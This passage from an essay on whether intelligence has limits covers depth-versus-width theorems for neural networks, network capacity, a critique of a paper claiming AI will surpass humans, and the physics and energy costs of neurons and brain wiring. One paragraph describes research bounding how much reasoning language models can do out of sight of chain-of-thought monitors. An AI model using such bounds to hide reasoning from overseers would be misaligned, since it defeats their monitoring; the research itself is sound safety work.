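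In his review *On Biological and Digital Intelligence* (2004), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel admired Hawkins's book but disagreed with its treatment of AI's long-term future. He complained that Hawkins had ignored machines able to rewrite their own code, whose intelligence could grow exponentially. He also suspected that the brain's methods suit neurons so closely that efficient software would need quite different ones. If he was right, the number of levels in the cortex is a poor guide to whether machine intelligence has a ceiling.

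Hawkins has since given levels a smaller role. He and his colleagues now hold that a deep hierarchy "is not required" for learning representations that generalise well. In their theory, the basic unit of intelligence is the cortical column, a piece of cortex about half a millimetre across whose neurons all respond to the same patch of skin, retina or other sense organ. A column that receives signals from a fingertip learns the shape of a cup by keeping track of where the finger is as it moves over the surface. Thousands of columns learn models of the same cup, and together they quickly identify it. Levels have the narrower job of recording how objects fit together, such as where the handle sits on a door. Hawkins and his colleagues have not yet tested this role for levels in a computer model. If the theory is right, though, a brain could gain a good deal from more columns working side by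 side, without adding any levels.

### One layer is enough in principle

Mathematicians have studied the same question for artificial networks, where they can state it exactly. The basic result is the universal approximation theorem, which the mathematician Kurt Hornik proved in a general form in 1991. It concerns networks with a single hidden layer, meaning one layer of units between the input and the output. Such a network computes

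g(x) = β₁σ(a₁·x + b₁) + β₂σ(a₂·x + b₂) + … + β_Nσ(a_N·x + b_N)

Here x is the list of input numbers and N is the number of hidden units. Each unit multiplies the inputs by its weights a, adds a constant b and applies a fixed response curve σ. The output is the sum of the results, weighted by the βs. Hornik's theorem requires σ to be continuous, bounded and not constant. Networks of this form can then approximate any continuous function f on a closed and bounded range of inputs to within any margin of error above zero.

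The theorem places no limit on N. *The Capacity of Feedforward Neural Networks* (Baldi and Vershynin, 2019) gives an example of how large N may have to be. Suppose a network has n inputs, each 0 or 1, and must answer yes or no. It can compute any such function with 2ⁿ hidden units. One way is to build a lookup table, in which each possible combination of inputs has its own unit that fires only for that combination. The network answers yes whenever a unit for a "yes" combination fires. This takes about a million units for 20 inputs, and more units than there are atoms in the observable universe for 300.

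If extra layers matter for intelligence, it is because they let a network represent some functions with fewer units. A network with one hidden layer can represent the same kinds of functions if it has enough units.

### What depth saves

The computer scientist Matus Telgarsky found a simple example of the saving. It starts with a tent-shaped function, T(x), which rises steadily from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 as x goes from ½ to 1. A small layer can compute this function using ReLUs, the most common kind of artificial unit, which output positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with 0.

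A second, identical layer that takes the first layer's output as its input computes T(T(x)). As x goes from 0 to ½, the first layer's output rises from 0 to 1, so the second layer traces a complete tent. As x goes from ½ to 1, the first layer's output falls from 1 back to 0, and the second layer traces another tent. Two layers make two peaks, three make four, and k layers make 2^(k−1), as Telgarsky showed in *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (2016).

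A network with one hidden layer needs a separate unit for each bend in the same zigzag, because each ReLU unit switches on at only one point and so can add only one bend to the graph. The zigzag from L layers has 2^L − 1 bends. According to *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026), a shallow network needs at least 2^L − 1 units to draw it, while a deep network needs three units per layer.

| Layers in the deep network | Peaks | Units in the deep network | Units needed in a single hidden layer |
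|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 15 | at least 31 |
| 10 | 512 | 30 | at least 1,023 |
| 20 | 524,288 | 60 | at least 1,048,575 |

Telgarsky had given the general reason in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015). If one zigzag function has k straight pieces and another has l, their sum has at most k + l pieces, but feeding one into the other can produce as many as k × l. With ten pieces each, that is 20 against 100. Outputs from units in the same layer are added together, while each layer feeds into the next, so adding layers can multiply the number of pieces, whereas widening a layer only adds to it.

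Deeper networks also have an advantage over networks with more than one hidden layer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states Telgarsky's full theorem. For every sufficiently large L, a network whose depth and number of units both grow as L² can compute some function exactly, while any network of depth L or less with at most 2^L units misses that function by a definite amount. In *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2015), Eldan and Shamir found that even going from two layers to three saves an exponential number of units for some functions of many inputs.

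*Deep Neural Variation Spaces* seriously qualifies the advantage of depth. Each tent layer doubles the steepness of the graph, so after 20 layers the slope is about a million. If networks are compared by the size of their weights, adjusted for this stretching, instead of by their number of units, the deep network's advantage in this example disappears. The steepness also magnifies errors. An input error of one part in a million doubles at every layer and can swing the output from one extreme to the other by the twentieth. The repeated tent is a standard example of chaos, with the same doubling of errors that defeats long-range weather forecasts. Noisy neurons could not use the repeated tent, and neither could a computer that rounds its numbers too coarsely.

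Hrushikesh Mhaskar and Tomaso Poggio proved that depth also helps with functions closer to ordinary problems than Telgarsky's, which nobody needs to compute. They considered functions of many inputs that consist of smaller functions, each with only a few inputs. For example, a function of eight numbers might combine them in pairs, then combine the four results in pairs, then combine the last two, using seven small functions on three levels. For reasonably smooth functions, and leaving constant factors aside, a shallow network may need (1/ε)⁸ units to keep its error below ε, because it treats all eight inputs together. A deep network laid out like the function needs about 7 × (1/ε)², because each small function has just two inputs. For an error of one tenth, the shallow network may need 100 million units, while the deep one needs about 700.

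This is the best mathematical support for premise 2, since many things in the world consist of parts that themselves have parts, as sentences contain phrases and phrases contain words. But the saving depends on the problem. If the eight inputs all affect one another and the function is not built from smaller ones, the theorem guarantees no saving. For the function above, three levels are enough, and the theorem gives no reason to add a fourth. Adding levels helps as long as the problems have more levels to match, and we cannot determine from mathematics how many levels they have.

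### How much a network can hold

A neural network of a given size can represent only a finite number of functions. Its knowledge is in its weights, and a computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits, so W weights of b bits each have 2^(Wb) possible settings. Each setting makes the network compute one function, so a given network design can represent at most 2^(Wb) functions. For example, three weights of 2 bits allow at most 64 functions, and a fourth raises the bound to 256. Modern networks have billions or trillions of weights, so their bounds are far too large to write out, but they are finite. No single limit holds for networks of all sizes, because adding a weight raises the bound.

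Baldi and Vershynin measured capacity more precisely, as the base-2 logarithm of the number of different functions that a network can compute, for networks whose units output only 0 or 1. On inputs made of 0s and 1s, the capacity of such a network is finite even if its weights have unlimited precision, because many weight settings compute the same function. The capacity is also an upper bound on the number of bits the network can take from its training data. To within a constant factor, it equals a sum over pairs of neighbouring layers, in which each pair contributes the product of the two layers' sizes multiplied by the size of the smallest layer up to and including the first of the pair.

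A network with 100 inputs followed by ten layers of 100 units has ten pairs of adjacent layers. Each pair contributes 100 × 100 × 100, or a million, bits, so the network's capacity is about 10 million bits. If the first of the ten layers is cut to 10 units, most of the later pairs contribute only 100,000 bits each, and the total falls below a million. This happens because ten units that are each on or off can form only 1,024 patterns, so the later layers can distinguish at most 1,024 kinds of input, however many units are added after them.

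The patent on stacked networks describes the same danger. Each level tends to pass on only the patterns it recognises, so a higher level may never receive details it needs for its own task. Commons's remedy was to pass on the unrecognised patterns too. Baldi and Vershynin proved that duplicating a layer never reduces capacity, so extra levels need not do harm, but a new level can use only the information that the levels below pass on.

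Baldi and Vershynin found that, other things being equal, shallow neural networks can compute more functions than deep ones, but the functions that deep networks compute are more regular. They suggest this partly explains why deep networks often avoid overfitting, which means memorising the training examples without learning the rule behind them. On this account, deep networks do well because they can represent fewer of the patternless functions that would fit the examples by accident. This helps when there are patterns to learn, but it does not mean that adding layers steadily increases what a network can do.

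### Representing a function and learning it

A theorem about what a network can represent guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft Research trained plain image-recognition networks with 20 and 56 layers. The deeper network could have matched the shallower one if its 36 extra layers had passed their signals on unchanged. Instead it made more errors, even on its training pictures. The team largely solved this problem by adding connections that skip over layers, and a 110-layer network then did well. A 1,202-layer network fitted its 50,000 training pictures almost perfectly but made more errors on new pictures than the 110-layer one. The team thought it was too large for such a small dataset.

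Arithmetic shows why data matter so much. Suppose a network has a million 16-bit weights and trains on a million pictures, each labelled yes or no. There are 2^16,000,000 settings of the weights but only 2^1,000,000 possible sets of answers. At least one set of answers must therefore come from 2^15,000,000 or more settings, which all agree on every training picture but may disagree about the next one. As the no-free-lunch theorem implies, the examples alone aren't enough to determine a good setting, so the network's design and training method must also favour functions that suit the world. Doubling the number of weights greatly increases the number of possible settings but adds no information about which one is right.

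The data must also contain the structure that the network is to learn. A network trained only on chess games in which nobody castles cannot learn when castling is legal, even if it has ample room to represent the rule. Likewise, a machine with more levels will recognise Hawkins's higher-order patterns only if its data contain them, with enough examples to tell them from coincidence. Engineers have measured how error falls as networks, data and computation grow together, and the regularities they found are known as scaling laws. These measurements are better evidence than any theorem for how much a larger network gains in practice.

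### Extra depth from reasoning in steps

Everything so far concerns networks that process their input in a single pass, such as a transformer that answers a question immediately. The transformer passes the preceding text through a fixed number of layers and produces one token, a word or part of a word.

A network with a fixed number of layers is limited on problems where each step depends on the result of the step before. Suppose a problem requires scrambling a number by a fixed rule, then scrambling the result, and so on for 10,000 rounds. If there is no shortcut, the rounds must be done one after another. A network with 100 layers that can do one or two rounds per layer will finish at most 200 of them. Making the layers wider won't help, because no round can begin until the previous one is finished.

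Language models get past this limit by writing out their reasoning. The model does a few steps, writes down the intermediate result, and includes that text in the input for its next pass. A model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens before answering can carry a calculation through as many as 100,000 layers in sequence. But a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, so the model must keep its intermediate results small or use more tokens to write them down.

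Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) made this argument precise in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without intermediate steps that people can interpret. They work at Google DeepMind and are interested in safety, because people can monitor reasoning that a model has to write down. They calculated upper bounds on this depth for Google's Gemma 3 models and wrote a program that does the same for any neural network. Their results also suggest that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their units for each token, have less opaque serial depth than models that use all of them.

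The way a network reuses its layers can greatly change the upper bound on its opaque serial depth, as two newer Google models show. Gemma 4 26B A4B writes one token after another, while DiffusionGemma is built on a similar network but produces text by repeatedly revising a draft. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts the bound at 21,235 for the Gemma 4 model and at 608,016 for DiffusionGemma, about 29 times as much, if people cannot interpret what passes between one revision and the next. If they can, the figure for DiffusionGemma is only 23,571. These numbers are far larger than the number of layers because each layer involves many operations in sequence. Since they are upper bounds, the reasoning that either model does out of sight may be much shorter.

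The number of layers in a network therefore doesn't limit how long a chain of reasoning it can follow. The same is true of the brain, because feedback connections send signals through the same regions repeatedly, and a person with a pencil can work through thousands of steps. According to *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026), the deep network that produces Telgarsky's zigzag needs only a handful of distinct weights, because it repeats the same operation at every stage. One small layer used 20 times can produce the same zigzag as 20 separate layers.

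This supports premise 2, since a network can gain levels just by running for longer. Running longer changes which functions the weights compute, but the weights have no more possible settings than before, so the bound of 2^(Wb) functions still holds. Errors also accumulate. If each step is right 99 per cent of the time and nothing catches the mistakes, a chain of 100 steps comes out right about 37 per cent of the time, and a chain of 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. Long reasoning therefore helps only a system that rarely makes mistakes or is good at finding them.

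### A claim of "probability one"

In *Artificial Intelligence without Restriction Surpassing Human Intelligence with Probability One*, Huang, Westover and colleagues (2024) tried to use universal approximation to prove that machines will overtake people. *Neurocomputing* accepted the paper in November 2024.

1. Every neuron and every synapse turns inputs into outputs by some rule, and the rule is continuous except for a finite number of jumps.
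2. By Hornik's theorem, an artificial network can imitate each of these rules as closely as one likes.
3. When the output of one such rule feeds into another, the combination is a rule of the same kind, and so the whole brain follows such a rule.
4. Replacing every neuron and synapse with its imitation therefore gives an "AI twin" that imitates the brain as closely as one likes.
5. AI also benefits from better algorithms, wider senses, more computing power, new materials, greater numbers and faster exchange of knowledge, so without restrictions it will in the end surpass human intelligence with probability one.

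The paper's five theorems cover steps 2 to 4, but the proof has a gap at step 3. It assumes that a small enough change in a rule's input always makes only a small change in its output. That is false for a neuron, whose output jumps at the threshold where it begins to fire. If the real neuron is just below its threshold, an imitation with a tiny error may fire when the neuron would not, and the mistake then passes to thousands of other cells and around the brain's many loops.

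The gap may not matter much for the conclusion at step 4. Real neurons are noisy, so the same brain would not do exactly the same thing twice, and a machine might think as well as a person without matching every pulse. The physical Church–Turing thesis, that Turing's idealised computer can compute whatever a physical process can, is also a more direct reason to believe that a machine could do what a brain does. But the theorems show at most that such a machine could exist, not which weights to use for hundreds of types of neuron and hundreds of trillions of synapses, or how to find them.

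More importantly, a perfect imitation of the brain is only as intelligent as the brain, so reducing the errors in the copy brings it closer to the original but never past it. The claim that AI can surpass people depends on step 5, which has no theorem. That step rests on an assumption that Huang and colleagues state outright, that AI in general grows exponentially, and on their remark that in theory people could connect an infinite number of chips. The theorems about neurons don't support the assumption of endless exponential growth, and they aren't needed if it is true. As Ord's growth equation showed, a quantity approaching a ceiling can look exponential for a long time.

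The paper never defines the probability in its title. One could define it using the chance that machines surpass people in any given year, if they haven't already. If that chance is always 1 per cent, the probability that it has happened is about 63 per cent after a century and 99.996 per cent after a thousand years, and it approaches certainty over time. But if the chance starts at a quarter and halves every year, because each remaining obstacle is harder than the last, the probability that it ever happens is less than a half. To reach probability one, Huang and colleagues would have to show that the yearly chance does not shrink like this. They set aside laws and deliberate restraint by assuming that AI develops "without restriction", but data, energy or good ideas could still run short.

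## How fast, small and economical neurons can be

Mathematically, a network can have any number of units or levels, but a brain has to grow them from living cells, supply them with energy and carry signals between them fast enough to be useful. Thicker axons carry signals faster but take up more space and energy, while axons below a certain width are unreliable.

### How a pulse travels

The fluid outside an axon is rich in sodium ions, which are electrically charged atoms, and the fluid inside is rich in potassium ions. Pumps in the axon's thin outer membrane maintain this difference, and at rest the inside is about 70 millivolts negative compared with the outside. The membrane also contains ion channels, proteins that act as tiny valves and open or close in response to the voltage. Faisal and Laughlin (2007), in *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation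 in Thin Axons*, describe the pulse as a repeating cycle:

1. The voltage in one stretch of the axon rises past a threshold, and sodium channels there open.
2. Sodium ions flow in, which raises the voltage further and opens more sodium channels.
3. Some of the current runs forward inside the axon and raises the voltage in the next stretch.
4. Sodium channels open in that stretch, and the cycle begins again there.
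5. Behind the peak, potassium ions flow out through their own channels and bring the voltage back down.

The pumps then return the ions to where they started, and this is the step that uses energy. Each stretch of the axon renews the pulse at full strength, so the pulse does not fade with distance, but each renewal takes time.

Myelin removes most of these renewals. It wraps the axon in layers of fatty membrane, leaving small gaps at intervals. The wrapped parts leak less current and have a much lower capacitance, which means it takes less charge to change their voltage. *Evolutionary neuroeconomic adaptations of fast-spiking neurons in the human neocortex* (Szegedi, Douida and colleagues, 2026) puts the capacitance of an axon with ten wraps at about 0.05 microfarads per square centimetre. Bare membrane has about 1. Current from one gap therefore reaches the next very quickly, and the axon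 renews the pulse only at the gaps. Fewer ions cross the membrane, so the pumps have fewer to move back.

### What speed costs

Without myelin, a pulse's speed grows roughly as the square root of the axon's diameter. A wider axon carries current forward more easily, because its cross-section grows with the square of the diameter, but it also has more membrane to charge. With myelin, speed grows roughly in proportion to diameter, as *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* reports, based on experiments going back to the 1930s. The gaps in the myelin are further apart in wider fibres, but a pulse takes about the same time to get from one gap to the next whatever the fibre's width.

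A pulse travelling 10 centimetres, a little less than the width of a human brain, takes 100 milliseconds at 1 metre per second and 10 milliseconds at 10 metres per second. A task that needs ten such trips in a row would take one second in the slower axons and a tenth of a second in the faster ones.

Doubling the width of an axon without myelin quadruples its volume. It also doubles the area of membrane and the number of ions that the pumps must return, so each pulse uses twice as much energy. Yet the pulse travels only about 40 per cent faster, as Vijay Balasubramanian, the physicist quoted earlier, explained in Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*. The volume and energy needed rise steeply for larger gains in speed.

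| Speed without myelin | Time to cross 10 cm | Relative width | Relative volume | Relative energy per pulse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 100 ms | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.4 m/s | 71 ms | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 m/s | 50 ms | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 10 m/s | 10 ms | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |

Squid use this method for their escape reflex, with an axon up to a millimetre wide, but a brain has room for very few axons of that size. A myelinated fibre needs only ten times the width, and so a hundred times the volume, to carry pulses ten times as fast. But thick, heavily myelinated fibres need more energy to maintain, even when they carry no pulses, according to *Short-range human cortico-cortical white matter fibers have thinner axons*.

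*Functional Trade-Offs in White Matter Axonal Scaling* (Wang, Shultz and colleagues, 2008) examines how mammals from shrews to whales handle this trade-off. Small brains rely heavily on thin axons without myelin, which are compact but slow and use a lot of energy per pulse. In larger brains, more of the white matter consists of wide myelinated axons, which are fast and use less energy per pulse but take up more space. The team calculated from the axons' widths that the fastest fibres cross the cortex in 1 to 5 milliseconds. To cover 10 centimetres in 5 milliseconds, a pulse must travel at 20 metres per second.

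Few fibres are this fast. In *Speed Limits in Mammalian Brains*, a set of lecture slides, Wang (2004) suggested that extreme speed is the main advantage of at most 5 per cent of axons, while the rest save space or energy. According to the slides, the slowest crossings take around a second. A large brain can therefore deliver a few urgent signals on time, while many others take longer than they would in a small brain.

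Wang and colleagues also estimated that the cortex's energy supply can support an average of at most about 7 pulses a second per axon, give or take 2. Single neurons can fire a few hundred times a second, so only a small minority can work near their top speed at any one time. If a pulse uses less energy than the estimate assumes, the brain could sustain a higher average rate.

### Why axons cannot be much thinner

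A brain could make room for more neurons by using thinner axons, but its ion channels are unreliable. A channel is so small that the heat-driven motion of molecules can open or close it. Changing the voltage only makes the channel more or less likely to open.

When a single ion channel opens by chance in a thick axon, the charge that enters spreads out and the voltage barely changes. The interior of a thin axon resists current much more, so the charge stays near the channel and raises the voltage there. If the voltage crosses the threshold, the axon sends a full pulse that its neuron never started, and the cells at the other end respond to it as they would to any other pulse.

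The finest axons are difficult to record from, so Aldo Faisal and Simon Laughlin, then both at the University of Cambridge, simulated them on a computer in *Channel noise limits the minimum diameter of axons* (2002). Their simulated axons were a millimetre long and between 0.025 and 3 micrometres wide (a micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre). Each square micrometre of membrane had 60 sodium channels and 18 potassium channels, which opened and closed at random as real ones do. An axon 1 micrometre wide therefore had about 190 sodium channels in each micrometre of its length, and one 0.1 micrometres wide had about 19. Below 0.1 micrometres, a single channel that stayed open long enough could set off a pulse, and the axon fired by accident more than five times a second. Doubling or halving the number of channels did not change this result.

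In 2005, Faisal and Laughlin repeated the calculation with John White of Boston University, using newer measurements of single channels. Accidental pulses became noticeable, at more than one every 50 seconds, in axons 0.15 to 0.3 micrometres wide, according to a passage quoted in BioNumbers' *Diameter of axon above which spontaneous action potentials begin to appear*. The rate rose exponentially as the axons got thinner, and below 0.08 to 0.1 micrometres the pulses were so frequent that the axon could no longer communicate. The thinnest known axons are about 0.1 micrometres wide, so evolution seems to have made them about as thin as this design allows. Laughlin gave Scientific American a higher limit, saying that axons become "impossibly noisy" at 0.15 to 0.2 micrometres, but in the published simulations that is roughly the width at which accidental pulses first become noticeable.

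Noise already affects axons above this limit. In their 2007 paper, Faisal and Laughlin sent the same signal down a simulated axon 60 times, with the channels behaving differently each time. The axon was 0.2 micrometres wide, the average for the fine fibres of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. It produced about one accidental pulse a second. The timing of the real pulses varied by 0.38 milliseconds at the start and by about 0.6 milliseconds after 2 millimetres, and the information each pulse carried fell from 3.5 bits to 2.6. Axons wider than 0.5 micrometres were reliable. These results come from models, but they held for animals as different as squid and rodents, and when the researchers changed membrane and channel properties by as much as half.

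Many of the axons that link neighbouring neurons in the cortex are only about 0.3 micrometres wide. Halving their width would cut the space they take up to a quarter, but it would bring them close to the point where communication fails.

### The brain's energy budget

The brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about 20 per cent of its energy at rest. In newborns it uses about 65 per cent. Balasubramanian and the other researchers consulted by Scientific American traced much of this energy use to signalling. According to the article, communication accounts for 80 per cent of the energy the human cortex uses.

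Mental effort adds little to the brain's energy use. Quanta Magazine's *How much energy does it take to think* (2025) describes a review of brain-imaging studies by the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and her colleagues, who found that a brain working on a task uses only about 5 per cent more energy than a resting one, or about 1 watt more for a brain that runs on 20 watts. The studies measured energy use indirectly, by tracking glucose and blood flow, but the difference is so small that most of the energy must go to keeping the network running.

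Researchers once attributed nearly half of a neuron's energy use to restoring the ions after its own pulses and about a third to restoring them after signals from other cells. They assumed that pulses wasted energy because sodium was still flowing in while potassium was flowing out. Later measurements showed that mammalian neurons mostly avoid this overlap. According to *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, a recent review, the sodium that enters during a pulse is only 25 per cent above the theoretical minimum needed to charge the membrane. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, therefore reduced the share of pulses to 21 per cent of the signalling energy in the cortex and gave the largest share, 50 per cent, to the receiving side of excitatory synapses.

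Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, divided the brain's energy use by purpose. They counted a neuron's combining of its inputs as computation, and the pulses and release of chemicals that carry the result to other cells as communication. Of the 20 watts usually quoted for the whole brain, they assigned about 0.1 watts to computation in the cortex and 3.5 watts to communication. The ratio depends heavily on what counts as computation, and would be smaller if the definition included more of the work at synapses. Even so, a brain that grows by adding neurons needs energy for the connections between them as well as for the neurons, and these figures suggest that the connections need more.

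Human neurons show signs of having become more economical. Szegedi and colleagues reviewed studies of fast-spiking neurons, which are inhibitory cells that keep the activity of groups of other neurons in time and are among the busiest cells in the cortex. They compared the human versions with those of rodents:

- Between 60 and 80 per cent of the human cells have myelin on part of their axons, compared with 25 to 40 per cent in mice.
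- Human myelin is thicker for the width of the axon. The axon takes up 0.6 to 0.7 of the fibre's total width, against 0.75 to 0.8 in rodents, and pulses travel fastest at about 0.6.
- The human cells leak fewer ions at rest and start a pulse at a lower voltage, so each pulse takes less incoming current to trigger.

A cell that leaks less also responds more slowly. Human fast-spiking neurons compensate with an additional type of channel near the cell body that speeds up their response.

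The energy savings are inferred from these differences, since nobody has measured them directly in the human cells. A comparison with rodents also cannot show when the changes took place, because our ancestors separated from theirs more than 70 million years ago. Neuroscience News' *A Striking Difference Between Neurons of Humans and Other Mammals* describes a study that narrows the period by comparing neurons of a different type from ten species, including macaques and marmosets. In nearly every species, larger neurons had more ion channels for their area of membrane, but human neurons had far fewer than their size predicted, and so fewer ions to pump back. Since macaques fit the general pattern, the change probably came after our lineage split from theirs, around 25 to 30 million years ago. The study did not include chimpanzees or other apes, which may share the change, and the human tissue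 came from patients who had surgery for epilepsy. The study is still fair evidence that evolution was changing how much energy neurons used fairly late in our history, which would be surprising if their design were already the best possible.

### Laws of physics and inherited parts

Some of these limits come from physics and would apply to any sensor at the same temperature. Betancourt and Machta (2026), in *Thermal fluctuations set fundamental limits on ion channel function*, calculated how well an ideal channel could detect voltage. The voltage depends on ions near the membrane, and because these arrive and leave at random, a channel has to average over time to get a reliable reading. To detect a change of 10 millivolts, the size that matters during a pulse, an ideal channel needs between 0.1 and 10 microseconds, depending on how wide its sensing part is. Real channels respond to such changes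 in about 100 microseconds, and in the fastest fibres they have to do so in about 10. They concluded that channels work within about a factor of ten of the physical limit, though they could not rule out that another kind of sensor could pick up less noise.

Pooling many channels helps a cell sense voltage more accurately, because their separate errors tend to cancel. An ideal cell that could sense charge over its whole surface would detect a quarter of a millivolt in 10 microseconds. But heat also makes the voltage of the entire cell fluctuate, which affects every channel alike, so beyond a certain density more channels add almost nothing. Real neurons have channel densities in the range where this happens.

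Physics only partly determines how thin axons can be. Heat will always make ion channels sometimes open by accident, but how often depends on how the channels are built. Laughlin compares a channel to a valve on a spring. A stiffer spring would prevent more accidental openings, but the valve would take more energy to open. A brain with a larger energy supply could therefore have channels that open by accident less often, and perhaps thinner axons.

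Speed and energy depend far more on the materials. Physics does not require signals to be as slow as 20 metres per second, and signals in metal wires travel millions of times faster. Neurons are slow because they send signals by moving ions through salty water and across membranes. Levy and Calvert estimate that a neuron's computation uses about 100 million times as much energy per bit as the theoretical minimum. Sodium entry has been found to be within 25 per cent of its minimum, but that minimum is for a pulse of the usual size in an axon of the usual kind. Neurons are therefore close to the best their design allows, though far from the physical limits.

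Evolution cannot easily change the design because it has to work with parts that have existed for half a billion years. The neurobiologist Heinrich Reichert compares this to building a battleship out of modified aeroplane parts. The neuroscientist Gerhard Roth thinks there may be little left to improve. Honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals have brains that look very different, but their circuits for vision, smell, navigation and memory have the same basic arrangement, which suggests that several lineages arrived at the same good solution. However, these animals all inherited neurons with ion channels from distant common ancestors. The similarity is therefore evidence that the arrangement is good for cells of that kind, but it doesn't show what brains made of anything else could do.

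### Diminishing returns

Laughlin doubts that brain function has a hard limit comparable to the speed of light. He expects a law of diminishing returns instead: "It becomes less and less worthwhile the more you invest in it." Information theory shows why this applies to the firing of neurons. If each second is divided into a thousand slots, each with or without a pulse, a neuron that fires once a second on average can convey at most about 11 bits a second. At ten pulses a second the maximum is about 81 bits, and at a hundred it is about 469. A hundred times as many pulses use a hundred times as much energy but carry only about 41 times as much information, because pulses are less surprising, and so less informative, when they are more frequent.

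In *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding*, Sengupta, Faisal and colleagues (2013) found the same pattern in simulated neurons. The largest cells conveyed the most information per second but the least per unit of energy. Cells also needed more channels to reach their highest information rate than to use energy most efficiently. Natural selection would therefore tend to favour cells just good enough for their task over the most capable cells possible.

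An animal's food supply can set a practical limit on intelligence if each gain in ability takes more energy than the last, although diminishing returns alone do not imply a ceiling. Suppose that each equal gain in ability required the brain to double its energy use. An adult human body uses about 100 watts at rest, of which the brain uses about 20. Three gains would raise the brain's use to 40, 80 and then 160 watts, which is more than the whole body now uses at rest.

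## How large a brain can usefully grow

A brain with enough energy for more neurons would still have to connect them. If each of U units has its own line to every other, the number of lines is U × (U − 1), or roughly U². Ten units need 90 lines, and a thousand need 999,000. As a brain grows, it must therefore use a larger share of its space for wiring or let each neuron connect directly to a smaller share of the others.

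Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, compares the human cortex with that of a rhesus monkey. Ours has about three times as many processing units (clusters of neighbouring neurons that work together) and about six times as many long myelinated axons. It therefore has more axons per unit, but it would need nine times as many axons as the monkey to keep the same share of all possible connections. Hofman estimates that each human unit connects to about a thousand others. Any unit can then usually reach any other in two steps, since a thousand units with a thousand connections each can reach a million.

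### The delay in a fully connected brain

Wen and Chklovskii (2005), in *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter*, estimated how slow a brain would be if every neuron were connected to every other. Such a network of n neurons has about n² synapses, each of which takes up space. Thin wires are slow and thick ones push the neurons apart, so the delay is shortest when wires and synapses fill similar amounts of space. The network's volume then grows as n², and its width as the cube root of n², which is n^(2/3). The best wire thickness, and therefore the signal speed, stays the same as n grows, so the delay also grows as n^(2/3), becoming a hundred times as long with a thousand times as many neurons.

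Wen and Chklovskii assumed that local circuits can tolerate a delay of about a millisecond. This allows about 10,000 neurons to be fully connected, roughly the number in one cortical column. A fully connected mouse cortex, with 10 million neurons, would have delays of about 50 milliseconds. A fully connected human cortex, with 10 billion, would have delays of several seconds, so ten consecutive steps of thought could take most of a minute.

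In their alternative model, which is closer to real anatomy, each neuron connects to its near neighbours and sends one long myelinated axon to a distant group. The long-distance delay falls to about 20 milliseconds in a human cortex and 0.6 milliseconds in a mouse's. It grows only as the square root of the number of neurons, so a cortex with four times as many neurons as ours would have delays about twice as long. Thicker long axons do not help in this simple version of the model, because they increase the distance between neurons by the same factor as they increase signal speed.

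The estimates are reliable only to within a factor of ten or so. They also assume a fixed number of connections per neuron, because nobody knows how much extra delay an additional connection would justify. But the model does explain why most long axons run through separate white matter. If they ran among the local circuits, they would push neighbouring neurons apart and delay the signals between them. The model also predicts a cortex about a millimetre thick, and the human cortex is mostly two to four millimetres thick. It does not give a size at which a larger brain stops being useful. Delays get longer as neurons are added, and there would be a ceiling only if the harm from longer delays eventually outweighed the benefit of more neurons.

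### The engineers' model

Three telecommunications engineers argued that humans have almost reached that point. Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick (1995), in *Biological limits to information processing in the human brain*, defined an intelligent system as one that compares its present situation with its memories. The more memories it can consult in a given time, the more intelligent it is. They counted every synapse as a memory, so an incoming signal must be able to reach all of them. Two delays determine how long this takes:

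- **Time at the synapses.** Each synapse takes about 2 milliseconds to cross. If each element connects to I others, every step multiplies the number of elements reached by I, so reaching M elements takes log M ÷ log I steps. With 10,000 connections each, a signal reaches 10,000 elements in one step, 100 million in two, a trillion in three and 10¹⁶ in four.
- **Crossing time.** The number of wires is I × M ÷ 2, and the volume of the brain grows with it. The diameter therefore grows as the cube root of I. Signals cross at 10 metres per second.

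Cochrane and colleagues worked out three cases for a brain with 10¹⁵ synapses.

| Brain | Connections per element | Steps | Time at synapses | Diameter | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way | 2 | 50 | 100 ms | 1.25 cm | 1 ms |
| Normal | 10,000 | 4 | 10 ms | 10 cm | 10 ms |
| Fully connected | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 2 ms | 100 m | 10,000 ms |

The two-way brain is tiny but slowed by its synapses, and the fully connected one is as long as a football pitch. The normal brain is fastest, with a total delay of about 20 milliseconds, split about equally between synapses and the distance signals travel. Cochrane and colleagues took this balance as evidence that the brain's wiring is close to the best possible.

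The diameters in the table are imprecise. By the essay's own rule they should be about 0.6 centimetres and 460 metres, though this doesn't change which brain is fastest. A bigger problem is that the formulas give similar totals for very different designs, about 17 milliseconds for 100 connections per element, 15 for 1,000 and 18 for 10,000. The engineers themselves described a broad plateau. If a hundredfold range of wiring works almost equally well, finding our brains within it is weak evidence that evolution has optimized them.

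### What faster signals would gain

The case against larger brains rests on a short sum about thicker axons:

1. To double the speed of a myelinated axon, the brain must double its width, which makes its volume four times as large.
2. If the brain consists almost entirely of such axons, its own volume also becomes four times as large, and its diameter grows by the cube root of four, about 1.59.
3. Signals now travel twice as fast over 1.59 times the distance. Since 2 ÷ 1.59 is 1.26, the brain works only about 25 per cent faster.

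When Cochrane and colleagues then allowed for the extra blood vessels, the gain fell to 15 per cent at four times today's volume and became a 12 per cent loss at eight times.

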